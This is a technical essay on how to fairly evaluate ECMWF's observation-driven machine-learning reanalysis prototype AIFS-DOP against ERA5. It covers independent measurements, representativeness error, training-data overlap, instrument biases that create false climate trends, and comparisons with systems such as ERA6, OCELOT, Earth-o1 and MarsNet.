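When ERA5 is the reference, any improvement on it counts as an error, and switching to a different analysis helps only a little. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored forecasts against both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses, but acknowledges that both contain errors. Direct measurements are a better reference, as long as neither reanalysis used them.

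The earlier example of a single temperature shows why. It combined a forecast with a typical error of 1 K and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 K into an analysis with a typical error of 0.89 K. The analysis would typically differ from a second thermometer of the same quality by √(0.89² + 2²), or 2.2 K. It would differ from the thermometer it used by only 1.8 K, because it already contains part of that thermometer's error. An analysis that copied the thermometer would match it exactly, yet its typical error would be 2 K, more than twice that of the combined analysis. *MarsNet* points out that scientists usually check reanalyses against the observations those reanalyses assimilated, and that this cannot establish which reanalysis is more accurate.

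Observations can also be independent of only one of the two datasets. ERA5 does not assimilate wind measurements from weather stations on land. If AIFS-DOP was trained on them, they would still be a fair test of ERA5, but they would make AIFS-DOP look more accurate than it is.

Measurements from field campaigns, in which researchers take extra observations in one region for a few weeks or months, are not always independent, because many campaigns send their data to weather centres as they collect them. Sentić (2022) describes a 2019 campaign over the eastern Pacific and the Caribbean that released 648 dropsondes, instruments that measure the air as they fall from an aircraft, and ECMWF's model assimilated their data. According to KIT's *Radiosonde and Dropsonde Observations during NAWDIC*, a more recent campaign over the North Atlantic sent its dropsonde data to the weather services' shared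 network in near-real time, and ECMWF assimilated those too. Lean and colleagues say in their slides that AI-DOP has trained on data available in real time, and not on the campaign data that helped scientists develop NWP models. However, the real-time data could include measurements from campaigns like these two.

Scientists have to check individual reports to know whether campaign data are independent. Lean and colleagues plan to add campaign data to AI-DOP's training, which may improve the model, but any campaign they add can no longer serve as an independent test.

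### Comparing a point with a grid cell

A weather station measures the wind at one point, while a reanalysis gives one value for a whole cell. Even a perfect cell average would differ from the station's reading. Meteorologists call this difference representativeness error, and it adds to the apparent error of the dataset:

apparent error² = true error² + mismatch²

Suppose a dataset has a true wind error of 2 m/s and the mismatch between point and cell is 1.5 m/s. If the two are unrelated, the apparent error is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 m/s. Instrument errors add to it in the same way.

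Mismatch also makes the errors of different datasets look more similar. If a second dataset had a true error of 1 m/s, half that of the first, the same mismatch would give it an apparent error of 1.8 m/s, only 28% smaller than the first's.

Differences in time and height add to the mismatch. For the contiguous United States, *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) used station reports within 60 minutes of the ERA5 value and aircraft reports within 25 hPa of the pressure level. At 500 hPa, 25 hPa is about 370 m of height, over which the temperature typically changes by 2.4 K, so an aircraft report at the edge of that range could differ from ERA5 by that much even if both were exactly right.

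Terrain causes similar problems near the ground. A station in a valley 300 m below the average height of its cell would typically be about 2 K warmer than the cell average. Scientists can correct temperature for the height difference, but wind is harder to correct because it depends on nearby hills, trees and buildings. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) compared station and balloon data with ERA5 on a grid of about 1.4°, somewhat coarser than AIFS-DOP's. The temperatures matched closely, but the winds matched less well because a grid that coarse cannot capture local wind.

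Only part of the difference between a reanalysis and a station is unavoidable mismatch. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* used 11,849 stations in the contiguous United States and kept some back for testing. At the test stations, the best method used reports from the other stations to reduce ERA5's typical error by 35.7%, which is a reduction of about 59% in squared error. Some of the error it removed may still be mismatch, since neighbouring stations often share the same kind of site.

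### Bringing the datasets to a common resolution

Mismatch is usually larger for larger cells, which puts AIFS-DOP at a disadvantage. Suppose the mismatch is 1 m/s for an ERA5 cell and 1.5 m/s for an AIFS-DOP cell, and both datasets estimate their own cell averages with an error of 2 m/s. ERA5's apparent error would be 2.2 m/s and AIFS-DOP's 2.5 m/s. If the scientists first averaged ERA5 over AIFS-DOP's cells, and its error stayed at 2 m/s, both apparent errors would be 2.5 m/s.

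Comparing the datasets at full resolution can also worsen ERA5's score. Suppose a band of wind 10 m/s stronger than its surroundings crosses one ERA5 cell, but ERA5 places it in the next cell. ERA5 is then wrong by 10 m/s in both cells, while a smooth map with no band is wrong in only one. The smooth map scores better even though ERA5 correctly shows that the band exists. Forecasters call this the double penalty, and averaging both datasets over larger cells reduces it.

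A common resolution is therefore the right choice for measuring how well AIFS-DOP estimates the large-scale wind, but it does not show whether AIFS-DOP could replace ERA5. A wind-farm developer who wants the wind at one site would use ERA5's 31 km cells, and in the example above would have an error of 2.2 m/s rather than 2.5 m/s. The comparison also does not account for ERA5's hourly values, which can show a front passing between two of AIFS-DOP's six-hourly maps.

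### Upper-level winds and surface variables

The upper-level wind result is probably the strongest evidence so far of the prototype's accuracy. AIFS-DOP uses neither a physical model nor later observations, yet its large-scale wind errors are close to ERA5's.

The percentage difference between the two systems' true errors depends on the size of the mismatch and the instrument errors. Suppose the apparent errors were 2.5 m/s for ERA5 and 2.6 m/s for AIFS-DOP, which is 4% larger. If mismatch and instrument error together came to 1.5 m/s, the true errors would be 2.00 and 2.12 m/s, and AIFS-DOP's would be about 6% larger. If they came to 2 m/s, the true errors would be 1.50 and 1.66 m/s, and AIFS-DOP's would be about 11% larger.

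The location of the measurements also matters. Balloons and aircraft provide plenty of wind data over Europe and North America, so an independent measurement there would usually be close to others that both systems had used. If the two systems had similar errors in those regions, that would be weak evidence that their errors are also similar over the Southern Ocean.

AIFS-DOP beat ERA-Interim on only "some surface variables", which ECMWF's article does not name. ERA-Interim is an old system, built on a 2006 version of ECMWF's forecasting model, but it has a finer grid than AIFS-DOP. Its grid spacing is about 79 km, so an AIFS-DOP cell covers twice the area of an ERA-Interim cell. If ECMWF compared the surface data at their original resolutions, beating ERA-Interim on any variable was a good result.

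AIFS-DOP may also have an advantage at weather stations that has little to do with how accurately it represents the atmosphere. It was trained to predict instrument readings, whereas ERA5 estimates average conditions across a grid cell. Stations tend to be in similar places, such as airfields and open grass, often in valleys. A network trained on hundreds of them could learn how their readings typically differ from conditions in the surrounding area, which would help it predict readings at independent stations of the same kind. This would not help on a forested slope where there are no measurements. For a fair comparison at stations, ERA5 would need a separate correction for these differences.

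### Humidity in very dry air

Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a percentage of the amount at saturation. ECMWF reports that AIFS-DOP overestimates it in dry places including the stratosphere and the polar regions, but does not give a cause. ECMWF says only that its results will guide improvements to the training data, loss functions, network design and resolution.

A small error in relative humidity can be a large proportional error in the amount of water vapour. At the 50 hPa level, air at 215 K typically contains about five molecules of water vapour per million, which is a relative humidity over ice of about 2%. A map showing 5% would be wrong by only three percentage points but would imply nearly three times the actual amount of water vapour. Such an error matters much more for studying ozone chemistry or the effect of stratospheric water vapour on climate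 than for following storms.

The size of the error is also hard to measure. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* discards balloon humidity above the 300 hPa level, about 9 km up, because the sensors are unreliable there and the reports correlate poorly with the reanalysis. The sensor problem is real, particularly for older balloons, but poor correlation would be a bad reason to discard data in a test of the reanalysis itself.

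ERA5 is not a dependable reference for humidity either, because its lower stratosphere is too moist outside the tropics. ECMWF's article does not make clear whether the scientists judged AIFS-DOP's humidity against ERA5 or against measurements. If they used ERA5, AIFS-DOP's real excess moisture in the lower stratosphere is probably larger than the comparison suggests. *Reanalyses in the age of machine learning* notes that observations do not constrain all variables in a reanalysis equally well, so a dataset can be a good reference for wind and a poor one for humidity.

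### Withheld measurements, years and regions

Scientists can keep back individual measurements, whole years or whole regions, and each choice tests something different.

Withholding individual measurements tests how well a system fills gaps between the observations it uses, and the difficulty depends on the size of the gaps. *MarsNet* withheld observations in two ways during its validation year. It withheld every observation in one four-hour window each Martian day, though the same instrument had usually supplied data within hours of the window. It also withheld all observations planet-wide for five days out of every 25, so the last usable observation could be five days old. *MarsNet* reports the two scores separately because an average would hide how quickly accuracy falls as the gap grows.

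Withholding some years of data tests whether a network has learned relationships that hold beyond its training data. *AIFS-SUBS* withheld 2007 to 2011. *OCELOT* (2026) describes an observation-driven forecasting system from the US agency NOAA that was trained on data from 2015 to 2023, validated on 2024 and tested on 2025.

Withholding a region tests whether those relationships work in unfamiliar places. The station benchmark is only a mild version of this test because its 11,849 stations are on average about 26 km apart. A better test for AIFS-DOP would remove every balloon, aircraft and surface report over Australia from training and input, leaving only the satellite data. The scientists could then measure the errors against the withheld reports. This would imitate conditions over a remote ocean in a place with good measurements.

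Observations used for this comparison must be withheld from training as well as from the input. ECMWF (2025) withheld microwave, infrared or conventional data only from the input of an earlier AI-DOP model, in forecasts for summer 2022. Those experiments show how much the trained model relies on each source, but the model had already learned from all of them.

### How much of the record was in the training data

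ECMWF's article describes only the first of these tests, the comparison with measurements that neither system used. It does not give AIFS-DOP's training years, so their overlap with the reconstructed period, 1981–2022, is unknown. The earlier AI-DOP model was trained on data from 2004 to 2021. If AIFS-DOP used the same years, its training data covered 18 of the 42 reconstructed years, or 43%.

The real share may be higher. A network cannot learn to interpret an instrument that never appears in its training data, so to make full use of the 1980s satellites, AIFS-DOP had to train on years when those instruments, or very similar ones, were operating. The simplest way to include those years would be to train on most of the record.

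Independent measurements do not remove this problem. Suppose scientists test the 12:00 map for a day in 2010 against a buoy that AIFS-DOP never used. If a ship 50 km away reported at 12:00 and its report was a training target, the network was trained to predict that reading from the preceding observations, which would also tend to improve its estimate at the buoy. The network would not have this advantage in a year outside the training data.

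The effect may be small. The AI-DOP archive holds 81 billion reports, so a network with, for example, 250 million weights would have more than 300 reports per weight and could not store most of them individually. But neighbouring reports repeat much of the same information, and a network could still store the broad pattern of an unusual season.

ERA5 can serve as a control when comparing AIFS-DOP's accuracy in training years and other years. Without a control, the comparison would be misleading because the observing system changes from year to year. If AIFS-DOP's wind errors were 5% larger than ERA5's in training years and 15% larger in other years, the difference would suggest that training on those years had improved its accuracy in them. Both sets of years would need similar observations, because the gap between AIFS-DOP's errors and ERA5's might also widen when data are sparse.

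A more thorough approach would be to train nine networks, each without a different block of up to five years, and use each one to reconstruct the block left out of its training. Every year in the resulting 42-year record would then come from a network that had not trained on that year. Producing the maps would still take about a day, but ECMWF would have to run the training nine times.

Until ECMWF publishes such a comparison or states which years it used for training, readers cannot rule out that the results for winds and surface variables owe some of their accuracy to training on the same years. The reconstruction might be less accurate if ECMWF extended it to new years without retraining.

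### Where there are too few independent measurements

The 648 dropsondes in the 2019 campaign contain less information than 648 independent measurements would, because they came from 22 flights and those released on the same flight measured much the same weather. If each flight counts as one independent sample, the uncertainty in a typical error is about 1/√(2 × 22), or 15%, compared with about 3% if all 648 dropsondes were independent. Comparing two datasets at the same points reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but it would still be hard to use one campaign to distinguish datasets whose errors differ by 10%. A single campaign also covers only one region in one season.

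Unused measurements are scarcest over the Southern Ocean, in the Antarctic interior and in the stratosphere, especially in the 1980s, because weather centres use almost every direct measurement they can get from these places. Many of the older measurements of stratospheric humidity are also too inaccurate to show which system is closer to the truth. If AIFS-DOP and ERA5 give different winds over the Southern Ocean on a day in 1983, there may be no unused measurement within a thousand kilometres to check them against.

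## Long-term trends and the changing observing network

Climate researchers use reanalyses to measure changes of a few tenths of a degree over decades, so errors too small to matter on a weather map can distort their results. If a dataset has random temperature errors of 1 K and is also 0.2 K too warm, its typical error is √(1² + 0.2²), or 1.02 K, so the offset would be barely noticeable in a comparison with independent observations. A constant offset would not affect the trend, but one that began partway through the record would. Such offsets usually come from a change of instruments.

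### How a new instrument creates a false trend

Suppose the temperature at some height stays at exactly 250 K from 1981 to 2022. One satellite measures it correctly for the first 21 years, and its replacement reads 0.2 K too high. A reconstruction that trusts both satellites shows 250.0 K until the end of 2001 and 250.2 K afterwards. The best-fitting straight line through the record has the slope

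slope = 6q(1 − q) δ / T

where δ is the size of the jump (0.2 K), T is the length of the record (42 years) and q is the fraction of the record before the jump (0.5). The result is a false warming of 0.07 K per decade. The lower atmosphere has really warmed by roughly 0.2 K per decade over this period, so the new satellite would change the measured warming by about a third.

A jump distorts the trend most when it falls in the middle of the record. The same jump four years before the end would add only 0.025 K per decade. One of the largest changes in the satellite network came close to the midpoint of the prototype's record. Bell dates ERA5's move to a new generation of satellite sounders, including AMSU-A, to 2000.

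The orbits of many older weather satellites drifted, which slowly changed the time of day they passed overhead and caused gradual errors. If a satellite first crosses a region at 14:00 and some years later at 18:00, it measures cooler ground in the later years even if the climate has not changed.

If the forecast model is biased, an increase in observations can create a false trend even when the instruments are perfect. For example, a model might always be 0.4 K too cold. If the analysis moves 20% of the way from the forecast to the observations in 1981, and 80% of the way in 2022 because observations are more plentiful, its cold bias shrinks from 0.32 K to 0.08 K. The record then warms by 0.24 K, although neither the climate nor the model has changed.

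### How ERA5 corrects instrument bias

ERA5's fixed model version prevents jumps from model upgrades, but not the effect in the last example. For the instruments, ERA5 relies on variational bias correction, or VarBC, which is the term b(x, β) in the 4D-Var cost function. It usually has the form

b(x, β) = β₀ + β₁p₁(x) + β₂p₂(x) + …

Here β₀ is a constant offset, and each p is something the instrument's error may depend on, such as the viewing angle or the thickness of a layer of air. In every window, 4D-Var adjusts the β values together with its estimate of the atmosphere. If a new satellite keeps reading 0.2 K higher than both the background and the other instruments, β₀ moves towards 0.2 K and the system subtracts it. The correction can also follow a slow drift.

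Bell calls the historical observing system a "zoo" and says VarBC is very effective at dealing with its biases. VarBC also compensates for a drift caused by ERA5's observation operator, which uses a fixed amount of carbon dioxide to calculate infrared radiances. As the real amount rises, the air becomes more opaque at some wavelengths, so the radiation reaching a satellite comes from slightly higher up. Higher air is colder in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and generally warmer in the stratosphere. After the correction, more complicated errors that vary with the weather remain.

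An error in either the observation or the forecast can cause the departures that VarBC uses to estimate bias. ERA5 therefore needs anchors, which are observations accurate enough to use without bias correction. Radio occultation is a particularly good anchor because it depends on precise timing and has very little bias. Where anchors are scarce, VarBC can wrongly adjust satellite data to match an error in the model.

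### The cold bias of 2000 to 2006

ERA5's lower stratosphere has a pronounced cold bias from 2000 to 2006, according to the ECMWF technical memorandum *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Soci, Nicolas and colleagues, 2020). *AIFS-SUBS* calls it a warm bias, but this appears to be a mistake, since Bell also traces the problem to a model that was too cold. He puts the error at 0.4 K.

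Several factors combined to cause the cold bias in the lower stratosphere. The model cools this layer by about 0.025 K in each 12-hour forecast, which would add up to 0.4 K in eight days if uncorrected. From 2000, ECMWF used a new version of B_cli (the long-term part of the background error covariances) that it had tuned to the modern observing system. This version gave the background more weight and confined each correction to a smaller area. That works well when accurate observations are dense, but radio occultation observations were too few until 2006.

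VarBC then masked the model's bias by correcting the observations instead. If the true temperature was 210.0 K and the model gave 209.6 K, an accurate satellite measurement would have a departure of 0.4 K. VarBC could set β₀ to 0.4 K, which would remove the departure and leave the analysis at 209.6 K.

ECMWF reran the affected years with the covariances it had used for 1979 to 1999 and released the result as ERA5.1. Bell acknowledges that this uses them to manage model error, which is not their purpose. UCAR, a US research consortium, notes that the rerun also brought back a more restrictive use of some ozone measurements. Replacing the faulty years with ERA5.1 generally makes the record more consistent, but as of ECMWF's 2020 memorandum, the global average temperature of the upper stratosphere was still unreliable except in roughly the latest ten years. ERA5 and ERA5.1 are very close in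 the lower and middle troposphere.

The effect of the cold bias on a trend depends on the years chosen. A constant cold bias of 0.4 K from 2000 to 2006 would change the 1981–2022 trend by less than 0.01 K per decade because the cold years lie near the middle. The same bias would add a false warming of 0.22 K per decade to a trend from 2000 to 2022, which starts with the cold years. Real cooling trends in the stratosphere are about 0.1 to 0.3 K per decade, so the error could cancel or even reverse such a trend.

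AIFS-DOP does not use the model that caused this bias, so it could be more accurate than ERA5 in these years. Comparisons of lower-stratospheric temperatures should therefore use ERA5.1 for 2000 to 2006. ECMWF does not say in its article on the prototype whether its scientists used ERA5 or ERA5.1.

### Volcanic eruptions and warming in the prototype

ECMWF reports that the AIFS-DOP prototype captures the effects of major volcanic eruptions well, along with variations linked to El Niño and the long-term warming of the troposphere and near-surface air over land. The article gives no trend figures, so it does not show how closely AIFS-DOP's rate of warming matches ERA5's.

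The two largest eruptions in the period were El Chichón in Mexico in 1982 and Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991. Sulphate particles from Pinatubo cooled the troposphere and warmed the stratosphere, according to Science Media Centre Spain's account of a satellite study, *Large wildfires and major volcanic eruptions had an impact* (2026). ERA5's physical model takes volcanic particles, greenhouse gases and ozone as inputs. ECMWF describes no such inputs for AIFS-DOP, so their effects presumably have to come from its observations.

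The volcanic result is good evidence that AIFS-DOP responds to real changes in the climate, because an instrument offset would be unlikely to appear just after an eruption, have opposite signs at two heights and fade over a couple of years. However, Pinatubo warmed the lower stratosphere by about 1 K, so a reconstruction could show the eruption clearly and still contain a false jump of 0.2 K.

Smaller events would test the prototype's sensitivity. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 had the same two effects as Pinatubo with only about 5% of the particle mass. The underwater volcano Hunga Tonga erupted in January 2022 and cooled the troposphere by adding water vapour to the stratosphere, raising the total amount there by around 10%. This increase would probably be hard to see in AIFS-DOP because its stratosphere is already too humid.

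Warming over land is the easiest trend to reproduce, since thousands of weather stations measure it directly and AIFS-DOP learned to predict such readings. Warming higher in the troposphere is a better test because measuring it depends on balloons and a long series of satellites. The stratosphere should cool, because more carbon dioxide makes it lose heat faster. An ECMWF assessment of climate models found tropospheric warming and stratospheric cooling at all latitudes in both the models and ERA5. ECMWF's article on the prototype does not mention a stratospheric trend.

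Stratospheric cooling would be especially informative because rising carbon dioxide also changes the radiances. If AIFS-DOP used the same relationship between radiance and temperature for all 42 years, this change would appear as cooling in the troposphere and warming in the stratosphere, the opposite of the real trends. The network could avoid these errors by learning from balloon data how the relationship has changed, but ECMWF has not reported a test of this.

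AIFS-DOP might also reproduce the warming trend without deriving it from the measured values. If its training data covered most of the record, the network could have learned that readings from newer instruments tend to coincide with warmer air, because those instruments flew in later, warmer decades. The presence of data from a newer instrument such as IASI would then be enough to make a map slightly warmer.

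Withholding the most recent years from training, as *AIMIP Phase 1* does with 2015 to 2024, would help check this. If a version of AIFS-DOP trained only on data up to 2014 still showed the right warming after 2014, that warming would have to come from the observations.

### Instrument bias and missing instruments in AIFS-DOP

ECMWF's article on the prototype does not describe explicit bias correction, and the AI-DOP team does not consider the problem solved. In April 2026, Boucher and colleagues listed strategies for handling systematic errors and a changing observing system among their next steps. In November, ECMWF still described planned and unplanned changes in the observing system as a challenge for real-time forecasts.

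A network can learn some corrections on its own, as GraphDOP did for viewing angle in *Learning from nature*. If two satellites fly at the same time and one reads 0.2 K higher, a network trained to predict both sets of readings has to learn the difference. But the training does not show which satellite is right.

Balloons and weather stations can help settle this, but balloon instruments have changed too. Sunlight made many older sensors read too warm in the stratosphere, so the move to better sensors looks like a cooling trend. A neural network that learned to predict the uncorrected readings could reproduce part of that apparent trend.

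How well the network handles a change of satellites also depends on how the scientists arranged its inputs. If each satellite has its own input, the network can learn that satellite's offset, but it cannot use a satellite that was missing from the training data. If all satellites carrying the same type of instrument share an input, the network can use a new one immediately, but the new satellite's offset may enter the maps uncorrected. ECMWF's article does not state which arrangement AIFS-DOP uses.

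Missing instruments are technically simple to handle. In an early experiment, Boucher and colleagues used Anemoi to train a model on gridded observations, and filled the empty cells with a marker for missing data. This lets a network run when a satellite fails or has not yet been launched, but the average temperature it produces may still change.

A network trained on squared error tends to move its estimates towards the average of its training data when it has less information. Suppose the temperature over some region was 0.5 K below that average in 1985 and 0.4 K above it in 2020, a real warming of 0.9 K. If the sparse observations of 1985 let the network recover 80% of the difference from the average, it estimates −0.40 K for that year. If it recovers 95% in 2020, it estimates +0.38 K. The reconstructed warming is therefore 0.78 K, which is 13% too small.

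ECMWF could measure this effect directly by reconstructing 2010 to 2020 a second time, without observations from sources that did not exist in 1985. Both versions would cover the same weather, so any difference between their long-term averages would come from the observing network.

AIFS-DOP has some advantages for studying trends. Each analysis depends on only 30 hours of observations, so errors cannot build up over months from one analysis to the next, as they can through ERA5's forecasts and bias corrections. It also needs no parallel production streams, which can leave small jumps in the record where they join.

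### Uncertainty in a trend

The prototype gives no estimate of its uncertainty, and ERA5's ensemble is little help in estimating the uncertainty of trends. All ten members use the same satellites and nearly the same model, so a satellite offset of 0.2 K would shift them all together without increasing the spread.

The same would be true of an ensemble version of AIFS-DOP, because every member would still receive the biased readings.

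To estimate a trend's uncertainty, scientists would have to vary the possible causes of false trends. They could train several versions of AIFS-DOP, each time leaving out a different satellite or adding a plausible offset to its readings, and compare the trends. In the simple record with a change of satellite at the midpoint, an uncertainty of 0.1 K in the offset between the two satellites makes the trend uncertain by 0.036 K per decade.

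### Extending the record before 1981

Regular global satellite soundings of the kind ERA5 relies on began around 1979, but earlier satellites also measured the atmosphere. Bell describes IRIS, an infrared instrument that operated from April 1970 to January 1971. When ECMWF assimilated IRIS data for the summer of 1970 in a 4D-Var system, the analyses improved significantly in the Southern Hemisphere and the stratosphere.

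Short-lived instruments like IRIS suit 4D-Var better than AIFS-DOP. 4D-Var can use the data from the first day, but AIFS-DOP would first have to learn to interpret the readings, and ten months of data from 1970, when there were few balloon measurements over the oceans, may not be enough for that. One solution would be to train it on IASI data degraded to resemble IRIS data, at least for the wavelengths that both instruments cover.

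There were no satellite soundings before 1969, so AIFS-DOP would have only balloons, aircraft and surface reports, and often almost nothing over the southern oceans. ECMWF could test it under these conditions by cutting the observations from a recent year down to those available in 1958, then measuring the errors against the removed observations. ECMWF should also repeat the test for long-term averages, since a model that reconstructs individual storms well could still bias the whole period towards a warmer, more recent climate.

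Other researchers have used both machine learning and physical models to extend records. *Generative deep learning improves reconstruction of global historical climate records* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GenCRest, which fills in temperature and rainfall maps from sparse observations. It was trained on climate models and reanalyses to generate sharp, realistic maps, and it estimates their uncertainty. It identified about 50% more El Niño events that appear in the literature but not in established datasets. Its results for 1981 to 2024 suggest that recent assessments overestimate average Arctic warming because interpolation smooths the maps. Smoothing could also affect AIFS-DOP's trends in the Arctic, where its temperatures already differ more from ERA5's than elsewhere.

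*Reconstructing Carbon Monoxide Reanalysis with Machine Learning* (2026) starts from a simulation of air pollution that uses no satellite measurements of the pollution. A neural network learned how a reanalysis with such measurements differs from the simulation, so it can apply a similar correction when a satellite is missing. The paper proposes extending the record this way to years before the satellites existed. This assumes that the simulation has the same kinds of error in those years, which is hard to verify without measurements.

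Both methods give up the independence from physical models that makes AIFS-DOP useful as a check on ERA5. A version of AIFS-DOP that used only observations would keep that independence, but there might be too few observations from the 1950s for it to produce useful maps of remote regions.

### ERA6 and ECMWF's plans

ECMWF states that ERA5 and ERA6 will remain the "trusted foundation" for weather and climate applications and the source of training data for leading AI models. It sees machine learning as a complement that could allow faster experiments and more flexible dataset production, and wrote in June 2026 that AI would probably play a role in the future of reanalysis. The AI-DOP team has more ambitious aims for forecasting. In their April slides, Boucher and colleagues describe a purely observation-based system running in parallel with the physical one, and list reanalysis as a possible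 product, with a question mark.

ECMWF is right to be cautious about climate trends, because it has published little about how AIFS-DOP handles instrument changes. A physical reanalysis can also get a trend wrong, as ERA5 did with its cold bias, but scientists have diagnosed that error and know which years to replace.

| | ERA5 | ERA6 | AIFS-DOP prototype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1940 onwards | At least 1950 onwards | 1981–2022 |
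| Grid spacing | 31 km | 14 km | About 112 km |
| Time between maps | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Ensemble | 10 members at 63 km | 11 members at 28 km | None |

Several improvements in ERA6 should make its trends more reliable. It uses weak-constraint 4D-Var, a version of the method that allows for errors in the model by adding a correction η at each step:

xₖ₊₁ = M(xₖ) + η

where xₖ is the state at step k and M is the forecast model. If the model keeps cooling the lower stratosphere, η can add the missing heat, so VarBC has less reason to blame the satellites. Estimating η requires accurate observations, and before radio occultation there were too few. For the years before 2007, ECMWF therefore uses a neural network to help correct the stratospheric temperature bias. Machine learning is already helping to produce a physical reanalysis, in a role where errors in the network would have less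 effect than in AIFS-DOP.

ERA6 also lets carbon dioxide vary when it calculates infrared radiances. It uses balloon records corrected for changes in instruments, and satellite data from 1969 onwards that no earlier ECMWF reanalysis had assimilated. Bell shows that 50% to over 100% more reports of key variables measured near the surface or by balloon are available than for ERA5. ERA6 takes its starting soil conditions from a continuous dataset, whereas separate starts caused jumps in ERA5. It also adds an ocean model.

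ERA6 represents extremes better than ERA5 because its grid is finer. When Storm Egon crossed the English Channel in January 2017, the strongest observed gust was 40.6 m/s, compared with 38.7 m/s in ERA6 and 32.7 m/s in ERA5.

ECMWF is producing ERA6 in parallel ten-year streams, each with an extra year at the start to let slowly changing parts of the system settle. A stream takes slightly more than a year to complete. According to the ECMWF newsletter of August 2026, the streams starting in 2007 and 2017 were running, and those starting in 1987 and 1997 would follow within months. The first release is planned for late 2027. The decades before 2007 will come later, but ECMWF has not given dates for them. Until they appear, ERA5 will remain ECMWF's main reference for the first 26 years of the AIFS-DOP record.

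## Results from other systems that learn from observations

ECMWF's prototype is a single model, so its results cannot show whether a weakness such as smooth storms comes from learning from observations or from ECMWF's choice of grid, loss and data. Other groups have made different choices, though their systems mostly produce forecasts rather than long reanalyses. Every forecast still starts from an estimate of the atmosphere.

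### AI-DOP forecasts and their starting states

Boucher and colleagues compared GraphDOP's forecasts for June 2022 with those of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physical model, at the same resolution. They scored both against direct measurements. North of the tropics, GraphDOP's forecasts of near-surface air temperature began with a typical error of 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the IFS, and remained more accurate until day four. Its near-surface wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. Higher up, the two systems were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS's errors grew more slowly. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which the team attributes partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow.

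The temperature result probably exaggerates GraphDOP's advantage, because a network trained on station readings can also learn how each kind of site differs from its surroundings. If both systems estimated the cell average equally well, a typical difference of 1.6 K between site and cell would explain the whole gap, since √(1.8² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.4. The upper-air scores are therefore better evidence of how well GraphDOP estimates the state of the atmosphere.

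A good short forecast limits how wrong its starting state can have been. Roughly,

e² = g²e₀² + m²

where e is the forecast error, e₀ is the error in the starting state, g is the factor by which that error grows, and m is the error that the forecasting model adds. If small errors double in a day and a half, g is 1.26 after 12 hours. A 12-hour forecast with a typical height error of 10 m must then have started with an error of no more than 7.9 m. GraphDOP matches the IFS at 12 hours, so its starting state can be worse than that of the IFS only if its forecasting step adds less error.

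This argument applies only to features that affect the next day's weather. The prototype has too much water vapour in the stratosphere, for example, but this would hardly change a forecast of pressure or wind. Smoothing a forecast also lowers its squared error, so two forecasts with equal scores can contain different amounts of detail.

In November 2026, ECMWF announced that it was running AI-DOP in real time. The system processes new observations every ten minutes and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest arriving. ECMWF says the runs demonstrate that such forecasts can capture significant weather events.

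The prototype may be accurate partly because it was trained on the years it reconstructs. The real-time runs could help test this, since a year of scores would measure accuracy outside the training period. But those scores would apply only to the modern observing network, not the network of the 1980s.

### OCELOT and Earth-o1

NOAA's OCELOT is similar in design to GraphDOP. It takes in 12 hours of observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and surface stations, and is trained to predict the next 12 hours of observations by minimizing a squared error. Its internal mesh of 40,962 points is about as fine as the prototype's grid. One doubt about AI-DOP's independence from physical models does not apply to OCELOT, because it uses the raw radar signal from ASCAT instead of derived winds and does not use winds from cloud tracking.

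*OCELOT* reports errors for 730 forecasts in 2025. The table compares its near-surface temperature forecasts with those of the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's physical model, and with forecasts that repeat each station's last reading.

| Method | Typical error after 3 hours | Typical error after 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCELOT | 3.2 K | 3.6 K |
| GFS | 2.8 K | 2.8 K |
| Repeating the last reading | 2.5 K | 6.7 K |

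At 12 hours, OCELOT is much more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last reading, which ignores the difference between day and night. At three hours it is less accurate, even though its input normally includes that reading, so its internal state seems to lose local detail. Its developers note that this version has no information about terrain height or coastlines. Near the ground, GraphDOP was more accurate than the physics-based model it was compared with, but OCELOT was not, which suggests that training on observations does not guarantee accurate surface temperatures.

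OCELOT's developers did not compare its scores with GraphDOP's, because the two systems used different observations, training years and forecast ranges. They have not yet tested geostrophic balance or conservation, so OCELOT's results do not yet show whether the balanced winds in ECMWF's prototype are a general result of this kind of training.

*Earth-o1* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that does not use a fixed grid. It learns from ten instruments on polar-orbiting satellites, three geostationary satellites and seven networks of direct measurements. During training, the developers hide some observations and the model reconstructs them from the rest. AIFS-DOP would need similar training to use later observations.

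At surface stations around the world, Earth-o1's reconstructions had a mean absolute error of 1.17 K for temperature and 1.03 m/s for the north–south wind. Gong and colleagues report that this matches or beats ERA5. During a heatwave in Rajasthan in June 2021, for example, Earth-o1 came close to the observed temperature of 36 °C, while ERA5 gave about 30 °C. Earth-o1 can estimate conditions at an exact point, which helps it in any comparison with stations. The scores are strong evidence only if the network reconstructed conditions at those stations without being given their readings, since otherwise it could partly copy them.

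Gong and colleagues also tested Earth-o1 with fewer observations. It kept most of its accuracy at 10% of the usual density, and the maps clearly deteriorated only below 5%. This is limited evidence about performance in the 1980s, because thinning modern data does not reproduce the absence of whole types of instrument in 1981. Thinned data can also still be dense enough to show most large weather systems. If satellite pixels are 20 km apart, keeping one in ten leaves them about 63 km apart on average.

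### MarsNet and the return to average weather

MarsNet shows what can happen when observations stop altogether. It uses temperature, dust and ice measurements from two Mars orbiters and dust measurements from rovers. Every two hours it makes a short forecast, predicts the new observations, and then corrects its state using the actual observations. Training adjusts both the forecast and the correction to make those predictions more accurate.

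MarsNet's developers tested it on three seasons of radio occultation temperatures that neither it nor any of the three Mars reanalyses had used. Near the surface, MarsNet's typical error was 4.2 K, compared with 4.4 to 5.4 K for the reanalyses, but it was less accurate higher up. At the Curiosity rover, its typical error in surface pressure was 10 Pa, compared with 20 to 46 Pa for the reanalyses.

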